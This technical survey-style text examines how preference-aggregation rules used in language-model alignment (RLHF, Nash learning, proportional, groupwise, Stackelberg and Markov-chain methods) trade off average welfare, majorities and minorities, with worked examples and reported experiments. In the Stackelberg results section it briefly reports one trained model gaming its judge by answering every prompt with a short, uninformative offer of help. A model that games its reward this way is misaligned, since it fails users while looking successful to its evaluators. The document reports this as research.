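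None of these papers reports that a major AI laboratory uses an equilibrium method to train its released models. Swamy and colleagues did most of their work at Google Research, which is evidence of research interest but not of use in products. The closest parallel Liu and colleagues identify is the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose developers replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps. To turn that procedure into an equilibrium method, a developer would have to use each response's win rate against the others in its group as the reward.

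## How much average user welfare each rule can lose

A win rate measures how often users prefer a policy's responses, but not how much better off those responses make them. Gölz and colleagues ask how much average user welfare a rule can lose because it learns only from comparisons. In their model, each user has a utility u(y) between 0 and 1 for each response y to a prompt. Each user follows their own Bradley-Terry model, preferring y to y' with probability σ(η[u(y) − u(y')]), where the sharpness η is the same for everyone. At η = 5, a user prefers a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 in 99.3% of comparisons. If the better response has utility 0.1 instead, the user prefers it in 62% of comparisons. The preference probability P(y ≻ y') is the average of these probabilities over all users.

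U(π) is the average utility that users get from a policy π. The benchmark is the single policy with the highest U(π), which someone could choose only by knowing every user's utilities. A rule's distortion is the largest ratio, over all populations, of the benchmark's average utility to that of the policy the rule chooses when given unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that users can get as little as half the benchmark's average utility, and a rule that always finds the best policy has a distortion of 1.

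### What comparisons can't reveal

Two populations can have the same win rates but different average utilities for responses x and y. In the first population, with η = 5, 19.9% of users get a utility of 1 from x and 0 from y, and the other 80.1% get 0 from x and 0.1 from y. The first group chooses x 99.3% of the time and the second group 37.8% of the time, so x wins half its comparisons overall. The average utility is 0.199 for x and 0.080 for y. The second population is the same with x and y swapped, so the averages are swapped too, but x still wins half its comparisons. The two populations therefore can't be distinguished from win rates, however much data is collected.

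This happens because the choice curve flattens as the utility gap grows, so comparisons understate strong preferences. A utility gap of 1 is ten times as large as a gap of 0.1, but it moves the choice probability only four times as far from one half (0.493 compared with 0.122).

A rule has to do the same thing in both populations. The best it can do is toss a coin, which gives an average utility of 0.14 and a ratio of 1.43. More responses make the problem worse. Suppose there are m responses, one of which is like x and the rest like y. Every comparison still splits evenly, so the data give no clue to which response is the valuable one. Whatever the rule does, it gives some response a probability of at most 1/m, and that response may be the valuable one. The ratio is then at least 2.16 with 10 responses and 2.45 with 100. As m grows and the majority's utility of 0.1 shrinks towards zero, the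 ratio approaches

(η/2)(1 + e^(−η))/(1 − e^(−η)),

which is about 2.53 at η = 5. No rule can guarantee a lower distortion for every number of responses if each user supplies only one comparison.

With two comparisons per user, a rule could use patterns within each user's answers. In the first population, suppose each user compares the valuable response with two of the others and answers independently each time. The valuable response wins both comparisons for 31% of users, while an ordinary response would win both for 25%. The bound still applies to rules that don't use such patterns, or more precisely, to any rule that never gives more than 1/m of the probability to a Condorcet loser, a response that loses to every other head to head. This includes RLHF and the maximal lottery.

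Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to recover more information. When utilities are weighted sums of known features, two comparisons per person can reveal the whole distribution of user types, under mild conditions. Asking people to pick the best of three responses or recording how long they take to answer can also help.

The bound worsens as users become more decisive, from 1.08 at η = 1 to 5.00 at η = 10, because hesitation carries information about how strongly people feel. When η is small, the choice curve is almost straight and win rates nearly reveal differences in average utility, though estimating them takes more comparisons. When η is very large, choices reveal little except each user's ranking. Gölz and colleagues suggest η = 4.6 as a plausible value, at which a user picks the worst possible response over the best 1% of the time and the bound is 2.34.

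### Why the maximal lottery meets the bound

The maximal lottery's distortion equals this lower bound, so no rule limited to one comparison per user has a better worst-case guarantee. The four-step proof encloses the S-shaped choice curve between straight lines, because the average of a linear function of utility depends only on average utility.

1. Let d = u(y) − u(y'). The curve σ(ηd) is steepest at d = 0, where its slope is k = η/4. For positive d, the curve stays below the straight line through that point with slope k. For negative d, it bends the other way and stays below the line that joins its values at d = −1 and d = 0, which has slope c = σ(η) − 1/2. At η = 5, k is 1.25 and c is 0.493.

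2. Since k is at least as large as c and utilities are never negative, both cases give σ(η[u(y) − u(y')]) − 1/2 ≤ k u(y) − c u(y').

3. Averaging over users, and over responses drawn from two policies, gives P(π ≻ π') − 1/2 ≤ k U(π) − c U(π').

4. Now let π be the maximal lottery and π' the policy with the highest average utility. The lottery wins at least half the time against every policy, so the left side is at least zero. Therefore U(π')/U(π) ≤ k/c, which is the formula above.

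One can apply the rule without knowing η or which policy is best. It competes with every policy, including the best one.

The same proof works when both players must choose from the same convex set, such as the policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference. The benchmark is then the best policy in that set, and the bound holds for any reference and any limit on the divergence. If a KL penalty replaces the fixed limit, the bound compares the equilibrium only with policies that are no further from the reference than it is. The bound therefore still holds under a heavy penalty, but it is less useful.

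### How much RLHF can lose

Without a KL limit, idealised RLHF always gives the response with the highest Borda score. That response does at least as well against the sampling distribution μ as the best response, but it may lose to the best response head to head. Gölz and colleagues therefore have to use the straight-line argument twice, once to compare the RLHF response with μ and once to compare μ with the best response, so their upper bound for RLHF is the square of the maximal lottery's distortion. They also construct populations that give a lower bound.

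| η | Maximal lottery | RLHF, at least | RLHF, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

For large η, the maximal lottery's distortion is about η/2, while RLHF's is between about η and η²/4. The following population, adapted from the paper's construction, shows how RLHF can do worse at η = 5.

| Share of users | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
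| 20% | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 16% | 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 64% | 0 | 0 | 0.11 |
| **Average utility** | **0.28** | **0.20** | **0.088** |

Here y₁ beats y₂ 50.3% of the time and y₃ 58% of the time, so the maximal lottery always gives y₁, the best response. But y₃ beats y₂ slightly more often than y₁ does, 50.9% of the time. If y₂ makes up 95% of the comparison data, RLHF chooses y₃ and achieves less than a third of the best possible average welfare. If the three responses are equally common in the data, RLHF chooses y₁.

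A KL limit can make RLHF's losses grow exponentially with η. In one of Gölz and colleagues' examples, at η = 10, about one user in 2,200 gets a utility of 1 from y₂ and 0 from the other responses. Everyone else gets 0.1 from y₁, 0 from y₂ and 1 from y₃. Nearly all the comparisons involve y₃, but the reference policy almost never produces it and produces y₁ and y₂ equally often. The KL limit therefore effectively leaves a choice between y₁ and y₂.

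Users prefer y₁ to y₂ 73% of the time, but both almost always lose to y₃. Because a few users strongly favor y₂, it loses to y₃ slightly less often than y₁ does, so the reward model scores it higher. RLHF then gives y₂ nearly all the probability, although the average utility of y₁ is about 220 times that of y₂. Under the same KL limit, the Nash policy's average utility would be at least a fifth of the best achievable.

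### Why the sampling of pairs matters

In both examples, RLHF fails because of which responses appear in the comparison data. The maximal lottery's bound doesn't depend on this, as long as every pair appears often enough to estimate the preference between them reliably.

RLHF can do even worse when the two responses in a pair are not independent draws. Suppose users form three equal groups, η is 5, and the first response gives everyone a utility of 1/3. A second response gives one group 0 and the other two groups 0.488. It beats the first 50.9% of the time, although average utility falls from 0.333 to 0.325. Gölz and colleagues extend this example to a chain of any length, in which each response narrowly beats the one before it while average utility falls towards zero. If nearly all the data compare neighbours in the chain, the reward model gives the last response the highest score. RLHF's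 distortion then has no upper limit, even without a KL limit. Gölz and colleagues warn that Arena's ranking, which also comes from a Bradley-Terry fit, could be vulnerable because the site shows new and highly ranked models more often.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) trace the exponential losses to a mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy. They study RLHF with clipped rewards, where the developer caps extreme scores before training the policy. For a representative range of KL penalties, they find that distortion grows roughly in proportion to ηB, where B bounds the difference between a response's log-probabilities under μ and π_ref. When the developer draws both responses in each pair from the reference policy, distortion is of order η, the same as for the maximal lottery, though the constant may be larger.

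This result greatly weakens the case against RLHF. The exponential example requires a response that dominates the comparison data but has almost no probability under the reference policy. Developers avoid this mismatch if they collect comparisons of responses from the model they are about to train, but they may face it if they reuse comparisons of other models' responses.

### Worst cases and ordinary cases

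A rule with a better worst case doesn't do better in every population. Suppose the two camps in the five-voter table have these utilities, again with η = 5.

| Share of users | R | G | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average utility** | **0.76** | **0.04** | **0.60** |

B beats R 53% of the time and G 75% of the time, so the maximal lottery always selects B. With uniform data, R has the highest Borda score, so RLHF selects R, which has higher average utility than B. The Borda rule's tendency to select compromise options helps users here, because the majority likes R nearly as much as its favourite and the minority gets no utility from B.

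A high ratio can also accompany a small loss. In the lower-bound example with many responses, replacing the majority's utility of 0.1 with 0.01 brings the ratio close to 2.53, but the best response then has an average utility of only 0.025 and the others 0.010. In the populations closest to the bound, every response is nearly worthless to the average user. The ratio also depends on where zero utility is set. If every response were worth at least 0.5 to everyone, no rule could have a distortion above 2, although the comparisons would depend on the same utility differences as before.

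Like the equivalence between the Nash policy and the maximal lottery, the bound applies to one prompt at a time. It also assumes an exact equilibrium, in which the trained policy wins at least half of its comparisons with the best policy. If it wins only 45%, step 3 gives U(π) ≥ [c U(π') − 0.05]/k. At η = 5, if the best policy's average utility is 0.5, the guaranteed average falls from 0.197 to 0.157. If the best policy's average is 0.1, the bound is below zero and guarantees nothing.

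Average utility also ignores how a policy's benefits are distributed. A response worth 0.5 to everyone has the same average utility as one worth 0.75 to half the users and 0.25 to the rest. Halpern and colleagues note that a more egalitarian measure, such as the product of users' utilities, would favour the first. A policy can therefore meet the bound for the whole population while serving some groups very badly.

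### Guarantees for groups of users

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the bound to groups within the population. They consider services that can use information about each user, such as settings or saved memories, to tailor responses. Training a separate policy for each group would work if the groups didn't overlap, but a user can belong to several at once. K groups can produce up to 2^K combinations, each with little data.

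Their method, GLHF, keeps one policy and one weight for each group. When a training user arrives, GLHF blends the policies of that user's groups, and the user compares two responses. GLHF then uses this comparison to update the policies and weights of all those groups. The final policy averages the blends from every round, so its response depends on which groups a user belongs to.

Brodkey and colleagues prove that, with enough data, no fixed policy can beat GLHF by more than a small margin within any group. The straight-line argument, applied within each group, then gives the same bound as before, about 2.53 at η = 5, for all groups at once. Each group's benchmark is the best single policy for that group. The data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population. No method can improve the bound when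 group membership reveals nothing about preferences.

The guarantee is stronger for groups whose members agree. It depends on the difference between the average utility members would get from their individual favourites and the average they would get from the group's best single policy. With unlimited data, GLHF's loss at η = 5 is at most 1.53 times this difference. If all members share a favourite that the KL limit allows, the difference is zero and the distortion approaches 1.

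A distortion bound that holds for each group may not hold for the whole population. Suppose three equally common types of user all get 1 from response A and nothing from B. One group contains types 1 and 2, and the other contains types 2 and 3. A policy that gives A only to type 2 has a distortion of 2 in each group but 3 overall, because type 2 counts towards both groups' averages. A developer can avoid this by including the whole population as one of the groups.

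Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF in two small studies, treating ratings as utilities. The first used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups defined by characteristics such as age and coffee expertise. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" Each training respondent supplied one simulated comparison and always chose the higher-rated option, with ties broken at random. The table shows the average distortion in the worst-served group, measured on held-out respondents.

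| Study | GLHF | GLHF without groups | NLHF | Uniform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| Answers | 1.07 | 1.35 | 1.36 | 1.74 |

These comparisons correspond to an infinite η, for which the theory gives no guarantee. With noisy choices at η = 4, the results were similar: 1.09 for GLHF and 1.27 for NLHF on coffee, and 1.06 for GLHF and 1.32 for NLHF on the answers. Even at η = 4, a training set of about 3,000 coffee drinkers is too small for a useful guarantee. At 95% confidence, the theorem guarantees only that no fixed policy beats GLHF in the whole population by a margin of more than about 0.85, and the largest possible margin is 1.

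The studies probably overstate the advantage for a typical set of groups, because Brodkey and colleagues used a reserved tenth of the ratings to pick groups, including some whose preferences differed from the average. They also did not test RLHF, so the results don't show whether RLHF serves groups better or worse than NLHF. In the coffee study, NLHF gave the whole population higher average utility than the uniform policy, which picks a coffee at random, but it gave several groups lower average utility, including the worst-served group.

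## What the equilibrium does with majorities and minorities

Suppose 51% of judges prefer y₁ to y₂ and the other 49% prefer y₂. Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium gives y₁ every time, just as it would with a 99% majority. With more than two responses, it always gives the Condorcet winner if there is one. It mixes responses only when a cycle or an exact tie leaves no Condorcet winner.

### The claim that Nash policies preserve diversity

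Papers on Nash learning often credit it with preserving minority preferences that RLHF would lose. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* makes the most careful case, arguing that the equilibrium will usually mix several responses because Condorcet winners are rare. In its model, each judge ranks n responses by drawing them one at a time, with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. For a fixed number of judges, the chance of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero as n grows. With three judges, it falls roughly as 1/√n.

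This result reflects the small size of the panels more than the treatment of minorities. In the same model, a randomly drawn judge prefers response i to response j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), where λᵢ and λⱼ are the weights. This is the Bradley-Terry model, so the response with the highest weight is a Condorcet winner in the population. Cycles appear only because a few judges are a noisy sample of that population, and the cycles would disappear with enough judges. Real data also look less cyclic than the limit suggests, since most of the 64-response samples that Hosseini and colleagues examined had a Condorcet winner.

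The claim is true in one respect, which is that when there is no Condorcet winner and no tie, the equilibrium uses at least three responses, while RLHF without a penalty normally settles on one. But a policy can mix responses without representing the people who disagree. Suppose 45% of judges rank D first and order A, B and C at random. The other 55% rank D last and divide equally among the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B. D then loses to each of the others, and A, B and C form a cycle in which each beats the next about 59% of the time. The equilibrium gives A, B and C a probability of one third each and D zero, even though D is the first choice of 45% of judges and each of the others is the first choice of only about 18%.

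### The Smith set and transformed payoffs

D gets nothing because it lies outside the Smith set, the smallest group whose members each beat every response outside it. Here the set is A, B and C. The equilibrium never gives probability to a response outside the Smith set, and rules with this property are called Smith-consistent. A response in the set can still get zero probability. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility* has an example with four responses, all in the Smith set, where the equilibrium gives three of them a third each and the fourth nothing.

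A different payoff might treat minorities differently. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* studies games in which the first player earns Ψ(P(y ≻ y')) for giving y against y', where Ψ can be any function, and the second player tries to minimize this payoff. Nash learning uses Ψ(t) = t, and the log-odds function corresponds to RLHF when Bradley-Terry holds. The paper finds exactly which functions give each guarantee, assuming that no two responses tie and that Ψ is continuous at 1/2.

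| Guarantee | Condition on Ψ |
|---|---|
| Always gives a Condorcet winner if there is one | Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2, and Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(1/2) for t > 1/2 |
| Also mixes whenever there is none | Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for all t |
| Never leaves the Smith set | Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for t < 1/2, and Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for all t |

The identity and the log-odds meet all three conditions. The equality in the last row means that the gain from a win equals the penalty for the corresponding loss. Fishburn's transformed margins had the same symmetry.

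Small examples, modelled on the paper's proofs, show what can go wrong without this symmetry. Take a payoff that penalizes losses but doesn't reward wins, with Ψ(t) = t below 1/2 and Ψ(t) = 1/2 above it. Let A, B and C form a cycle in which each win has probability 0.6, and let each of them beat D with probability 0.51. Against an equal mixture of A, B and C, responding with A earns (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.4)/3 = 0.467, while responding with D earns 0.49. D earns at least 0.49 against any opponent, so the equilibrium always responds with D, even though D loses to every other response.

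Now suppose the payoff doubles the margin of a win, so that Ψ(t) = 1/2 + 2(t − 1/2) for t above 1/2. The equilibrium then mixes when it should, but it can put probability on policies outside the Smith set. If every member of one 60–40 cycle beats every member of a second 60–40 cycle with probability 0.51, the equilibrium gives the second cycle 24% of the probability.

Preference models can introduce such an asymmetry by accident when their two probabilities for a pair don't add up to 1. *Fundamental Limits* warns that a policy trained on such a model may leave the Smith set.

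No payoff in the table helps the 49%, because even the weakest condition makes the equilibrium give y₁ every time.

### Preference matching

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) proposed a more demanding goal, preference matching, in which the probability of each response reflects how many people favour it. Under Bradley-Terry with η = 1, the target policy is proportional to exp(r(y)). For two responses, this reproduces the 51–49 split. With more responses, the ratio of any two responses' probabilities matches the ratio in which judges choose between them.

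A game that always gives the Condorcet winner can't match preferences, since Bradley-Terry preferences have a Condorcet winner unless there is a tie for first place. *Fundamental Limits* proves that the remaining games in the family can't do it either, provided that Ψ is smooth. Write πᵢ for the target probability of response i, which must be positive for every response. The theorem assumes that

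- when both players give the same response, the payoff is a constant C,
- when the first gives i and the second gives j, the payoff is f(πᵢ/πⱼ) for some smooth function f, and
- neither C nor f depends on the target policy or on the number of responses, n.

The second assumption fits Bradley-Terry preferences because the probability that i beats j, πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ), depends only on the ratio πᵢ/πⱼ. By the theorem, no such payoff makes the target the unique solution for every possible target.

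1. If the target is the only solution, it must earn the same expected payoff against every response j that the opponent could give. Otherwise, one could adjust the policy slightly without lowering the payoff it guarantees, which would produce a second solution. So Cπⱼ + Σ_{i≠j} πᵢ f(πᵢ/πⱼ) is the same for every j.

2. This must hold for every target, so it must survive moving a little probability from one response to another. Comparing the effect on two different values of j shows that f(x) must have the form b + c/x. (A multiple of log x would also survive this comparison, but it fails when put back into the equation in step 1.)

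3. With this f, the sum in step 1 equals b + [C + (n − 1)c − b]πⱼ. It is the same for every j only if b = C + (n − 1)c. If c isn't zero, the payoff has to change with n, which the assumptions forbid. If c is zero, every payoff equals C, and every policy is a solution.

Allowing the payoff to depend on n removes the obstacle. One payoff that works is −πⱼ/πᵢ when the responses differ and n − 1 when they are the same. The first player then gains by matching the opponent's response, as in matching pennies, and the sizes of the payoffs make the target the best way to randomise. For a language model, however, n is the number of possible texts, which is enormous and usually unknown.

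The theorem also doesn't cover KL penalties, and matching can be easy with one. Suppose Bradley-Terry holds and the payoff is the log-odds, r(y) − r(y'). The opponent's response y' then subtracts the same amount from the payoff of each of the first player's possible responses, so the penalised equilibrium is the same as the RLHF policy. With τ = 1 and a uniform reference, this is the matching policy. With a non-uniform reference, it no longer matches. If the reference gives y₂ nine times as often as y₁, then y₁ gets only about 10% of the probability even when 51% prefer it. The 2024 paper changes the penalty in RLHF to achieve matching.

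Ordinary Nash learning comes close to matching only when opinion is nearly even. With two responses, a uniform reference and τ = 0.25, a response that 51% of judges prefer gets 51% of the probability, but one that 90% prefer gets 83%. It is also unclear what matching should mean when Bradley-Terry fails. For example, when preferences form a cycle, no policy can give every pair of responses probabilities in the same ratio as judges' choices between them.

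### Population-proportional alignment

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, work directly with shares of the population instead of a game. They assume that every judge has a strict ranking, and they want each response's probability to be at least some fraction of the share of judges who rank it first. Random dictatorship would match these shares exactly, but pairwise comparisons don't always reveal them. For example, two different populations can produce the same preference table. In the first, equal thirds of the judges hold the rankings y₁ > y₂ > y₃, y₂ > y₁ > y₃ and y₃ > y₁ > y₂. In the second, two-thirds hold y₁ > y₂ > y₃ and one-third hold y₃ > y₂ > y₁. A third of the judges in the first population rank y₂ first, but nobody in the second does.

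The table does set an upper limit. Let u(y) be the lowest probability with which y beats any rival. Everyone who ranks y first prefers it to every rival, so the share of such judges, w(y), can't exceed u(y). Kim and colleagues set

π(y) = u(y)/Σ_z u(z), which guarantees that π(y)/w(y) ≥ 1/Σ_z u(z).

In the ambiguous example, the rule gives y₁ half the probability and the others a quarter each, so every response gets at least three-quarters of its share in either population. In the five-voter table, the values of u are 0.4 for R, 0 for G and 0.6 for B, which are the first-choice shares. The rule gives D 27%, while the equilibrium gave it nothing. In the three-response cycle, the values of u add up to only 0.9. They would add up to at least 1 if every judge had a ranking, so not every judge has one and the guarantee doesn't apply.

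Any fixed guarantee that holds for all populations must be weak when there are many responses. If every pair ties, half the judges may rank one response first and the other half may rank it last, but the pairwise table doesn't show which response it is. So no rule based on pairwise data can guarantee every response a probability greater than 2/M times the share of judges who rank it first, where M is the number of responses.

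The rule does not guarantee that a Condorcet winner gets all the probability, and no rule can if it gives the 49% minority's choice some of the probability. It also lacks the maximal lottery's protection against copies. If B appears twice in the five-voter table and judges split evenly between the copies, each copy has a u of 0.5, and R's share falls from 40% to 29%. This is a serious weakness for language models, which can word the same answer in many ways.

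Under the proportional rule, unlike the equilibrium, extra support never hurts a response, and a group has less to gain by lying. Suppose three groups of judges favour y₁, y₂ and y₃ and make up 34.3%, 32.3% and 33.3% of the population, and each group is evenly split between the other two responses. The equilibrium always gives y₁. If everyone in the third group claims to prefer y₂ to y₁, this creates a cycle in which y₂ beats y₁ by a large margin, and the equilibrium gives y₃ 94% of the time. Under the proportional rule, the same lie raises the probability of y₃ from 33% to 37%.

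Developers can also choose a compromise by making π(y) proportional to u(y) exp(βu(y)). Raising β from 0 to 10 increases B's share in the five-voter table from 60% to 92%. As β grows further, the policy approaches always giving the response with the highest u, even when preferences form a cycle.

Kim and colleagues tested the rule on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films and on a small language model, Qwen2.5 3B. The last column of the table gives the lowest ratio of a response's probability to its share of the population. The opponent is a uniform policy in the film test and the starting model in the other tests.

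| Test | Method | Win rate | Lowest ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Proportional rule | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Films | NLHF | 77.1% | 0 |
| Films | RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Favourite colours | Proportional rule | 61.6% | 0.09 |
| Favourite colours | DPO | 85.7% | 0.00 |
| Simple or expert answers | Proportional rule | 76.1% | 0.14 |
| Simple or expert answers | DPO | 77.0% | 0.13 |
| Friendly or unfriendly answers | Proportional rule | 84.0% | 0.50 |
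| Friendly or unfriendly answers | DPO | 84.8% | 0.38 |

The film results match the theory, though proportionality greatly lowers the win rate. The language-model results are weaker. In simulations with 20 options and preferences generated as for the ten colours, the theoretical guarantee averaged 0.34, so a ratio of 0.09 means training fell well short of the rule. For simple or expert answers, the rule barely improved on DPO. In the last two tests, GPT-4.1 both wrote the groups' favourite answers and classified the trained model's output, which adds noise. Kim and colleagues left NLHF out of the language-model tests because it can't train on a fixed set of comparisons.

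### Majority rule or shares

When there are two options, majority rule satisfies more people on average than a policy that picks each option as often as the judges do. It also corrects mistakes. If 90% of judges answer an arithmetic question correctly and 10% get it wrong, a policy that matches those proportions is wrong one time in ten, while one that follows the majority is always right. Halpern and colleagues observe that treating disagreement as noise has worked well on tasks where judges largely agree, but that ideas of correct behaviour often differ across backgrounds and cultures.

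The case for shares is stronger for questions of that kind than in an election, which needs one winner. A language model answers the same question many times, and if it always gives the view of the 51%, its users never see the other one. Shares are also steadier, since moving two judges in a hundred from one side to the other shifts the policy by two percentage points instead of reversing it.

But a random draw doesn't match answers to the people who want them. Under a 51–49 split, everyone in either camp gets the minority's answer 49% of the time. If a user's camp is known, the model can do better. In an example from Brodkey and colleagues, two equal camps each get a utility of 1 from their own answer and 0 from the other. Every fixed policy averages 1/2, while giving each camp its own answer averages 1.

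If the model can't tell users apart, an answer that sets out both views may serve them better than following the majority or giving each view in proportion to its support. Suppose 51% of judges rank X first and Y last, 49% rank Y first and X last, and everyone ranks a balanced answer, Z, second. Each judge gets a utility of 1 from their favourite, 0.9 from Z and 0 from their last choice. The equilibrium always gives X, for an average utility of 0.51. Giving each answer in proportion to its first-choice share averages 0.50, because nobody ranks Z first, and Kim and colleagues' rule averages 0.63. Always giving Z would average 0.9. If two in a hundred judges moved Z above X, Z would be the Condorcet winner and the equilibrium would always give it.

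## Alternatives to the two-player equilibrium

The two-player equilibrium comes from a game in which both players choose at the same time. Three recent proposals change this set-up. One lets the second player see the first player's response, another replaces the game with a random walk over responses, and the third adds more players.

### A leader and a follower

Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, borrow a type of game named after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, in which one player moves first. The leader commits to a response y. The follower sees y and gives a response y' that judges should prefer to it. Without a KL penalty, the leader solves

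maximise E[min over y' of P(y ≻ y')],

where the average is over responses y drawn from the leader's policy. The minimum sits inside the average because the follower sees the response itself. If the follower saw only the leader's policy, the minimum would move outside and the leader's best choice would be the maximal lottery again.

The leader gains nothing by randomising, because the follower replies after the draw, so its best choice is the response with the highest worst-case win rate. In the three-response cycle, the worst-case win rates are 0.3 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.2 for C, so the leader chooses B and the follower replies with A. In the five-voter table, the leader chooses B and the follower can do no better than repeat it. The leader always chooses a Condorcet winner if there is one, since every other response loses to it.

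The minimax rule, also called the Simpson–Kramer rule in voting theory, picks the response whose worst pairwise loss is smallest. It suits a user who will receive only one answer. But when every response loses to some other response, it lacks the maximal lottery's guarantee of winning at least half the time on average against any opponent.

The rule can also choose a response that loses to every other response. In the earlier example, 45% of judges rank D first and 55% rank it last, while A, B and C form a cycle with win rates of about 59%. D's worst win rate is 45%, compared with about 41% for each of A, B and C, so the leader always chooses D, although the equilibrium never uses it.

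The leader's choice can also change abruptly. Suppose 40% of judges rank A > B > C, 25% rank B > C > A and 35% rank C > A > B. Each option's worst win rate then equals its share of first choices, so the leader chooses A, while the equilibrium assigns A, B and C probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%. If 3% of all judges move from the first group to the third, the leader switches to C, but the equilibrium probabilities change by at most six percentage points.

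KL penalties make the leader's choice gradual. The follower's policy becomes

ω(y' | y) ∝ ω_ref(y' | y) exp(P(y' ≻ y)/τ),

and the leader's is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(v(y)/τ). Here v(y) is y's average win rate against the follower's reply, plus τ times the follower's KL divergence from its reference ω_ref. With τ = 0.1 for both players and uniform references, the leader gives A 27% of the time, B 62% and C 11%. Pásztor and colleagues prove that the solution is unique when both penalties are positive. Their proof leaves the follower's KL term out of v(y), although their objective includes it. Uniqueness still holds, but their formula would give 25%, 67% and 8%.

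### Using the follower to refine answers

After training, the follower can revise an answer that a user rejects. The leader writes the first answer, the follower replies to it, and the follower can then reply to its own reply. In the three-response cycle, the answers are B, then A, then C.

Pásztor and colleagues illustrate the benefit with Condorcet's even cycle and a user whose favourite is A. The equilibrium gives each response a third of the time, so independent draws from it include A with probability 56% after two draws and 70% after three. With the follower, the probabilities are 67% and 100%. Drawing at random without repeats would do just as well, so the advantage in this example comes from never showing the same answer twice rather than from knowing what judges prefer.

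The follower also learns from the whole population's preferences, so it can't adapt to what a particular user dislikes about an answer. In the five-voter table, the two voters who rank B last would ask for another answer and get B again, unless a KL penalty made the follower vary its replies.

### Results for Stackelberg learning

The training algorithm, StackelbergGDA, uses one language model for both roles. The model first answers a prompt as the leader. It then replies as the follower, given the prompt, its first answer and an instruction to improve on that answer. Each update trains the leader to raise its win rate against the follower and the follower to lower it, usually with more weight on the follower's part of the update. As with plain self-play, the theory guarantees convergence only for the average of the policies.

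For the main experiment, Pásztor and colleagues trained five reward models on HelpSteer2, one for each quality that its raters scored. They defined the preference for one response over another as the share of the five models that scored the first at least as high as the second. With 20 responses per prompt, 57% of prompts had at least one cycle. That figure overstates how often a Condorcet winner is missing, since one can still exist when the cycle is among weaker responses. Some cycles may also result from reward model errors, because four of the five models agreed with held-out ratings only 59% to 65% of the time.

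The table shows how often StackelbergGDA's responses beat those of a model trained with Nash-MD.

| Starting model | Leader's answer | Follower's revision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 50.3% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 36.2% | 49.3% |

With the smallest model, the follower learned to improve the answers it was given. When it revised the Nash-MD model's answers, its revisions beat the originals 60% of the time, while the Nash-MD model's revisions of its own answers won 49%. With the larger models, StackelbergGDA needed two responses to match one from Nash-MD. More tuning might narrow the gap, and the 3B leader was still improving when training stopped.

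The judge was also easy to exploit, since two of its five criteria favoured short, simple answers. One 1.5B model beat its starting model 85% of the time by replying to every prompt with a brief, uninformative offer of help.

A larger test started from Tulu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model, and used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge during training. On AlpacaEval 2.0, with the correction for length, the starting model won 8.8% of comparisons with the baseline, a DPO version of it won 33.4%, the leader 35.0% and the follower 44.6%. Without the correction, the DPO version won 40.2% and the follower 34.5%. The follower also passed fewer tests of checkable instructions, such as length limits, at 61.9% compared with 71.7% for the leader. The starting model's score fell by a similar amount when it had to revise an answer, so the longer prompt may partly explain the drop.

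### A random walk over responses

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* in effect keeps the follower and drops the leader. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, argue that an equilibrium against an adversary is unduly pessimistic, and that improving a current answer is a more natural model of refinement. Their method, Markov Chain from Human Feedback (MCHF), moves from response y to response y' with probability

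K(y → y') = π_ref(y') exp(U(y, y'))/Z(y),

where U(y, y') is larger the more judges prefer y' to y, and Z(y) makes the probabilities add up to 1. One choice for U is (P(y' ≻ y) − 1/2)/τ, which makes each step the same as a reply from the penalised follower, if the follower's reference is π_ref. The policy is the long-run distribution of the walk.

For the three-response cycle, with a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the probabilities of each move are as follows.

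| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 11.4% | 4.2% | 84.4% |
| **B** | 72.1% | 26.5% | 1.3% |
| **C** | 0.6% | 94.6% | 4.7% |

In the long run, the probability of being at each response must equal the probability of arriving there. For A, this means

p(A) = 0.114 p(A) + 0.721 p(B) + 0.006 p(C).

Solving this with the corresponding equation for B, and the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1, gives 32% for A, 39% for B and 29% for C. The maximal lottery gives 50%, 33% and 17%. Weakening the penalty brings the penalised equilibrium closer to the maximal lottery but doesn't bring the walk closer.

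| τ | Random walk: A, B, C | Penalised equilibrium: A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32%, 36%, 32% | 32%, 36%, 32% |
| 0.1 | 32%, 39%, 29% | 37%, 44%, 20% |
| 0.01 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 49%, 35%, 16% |

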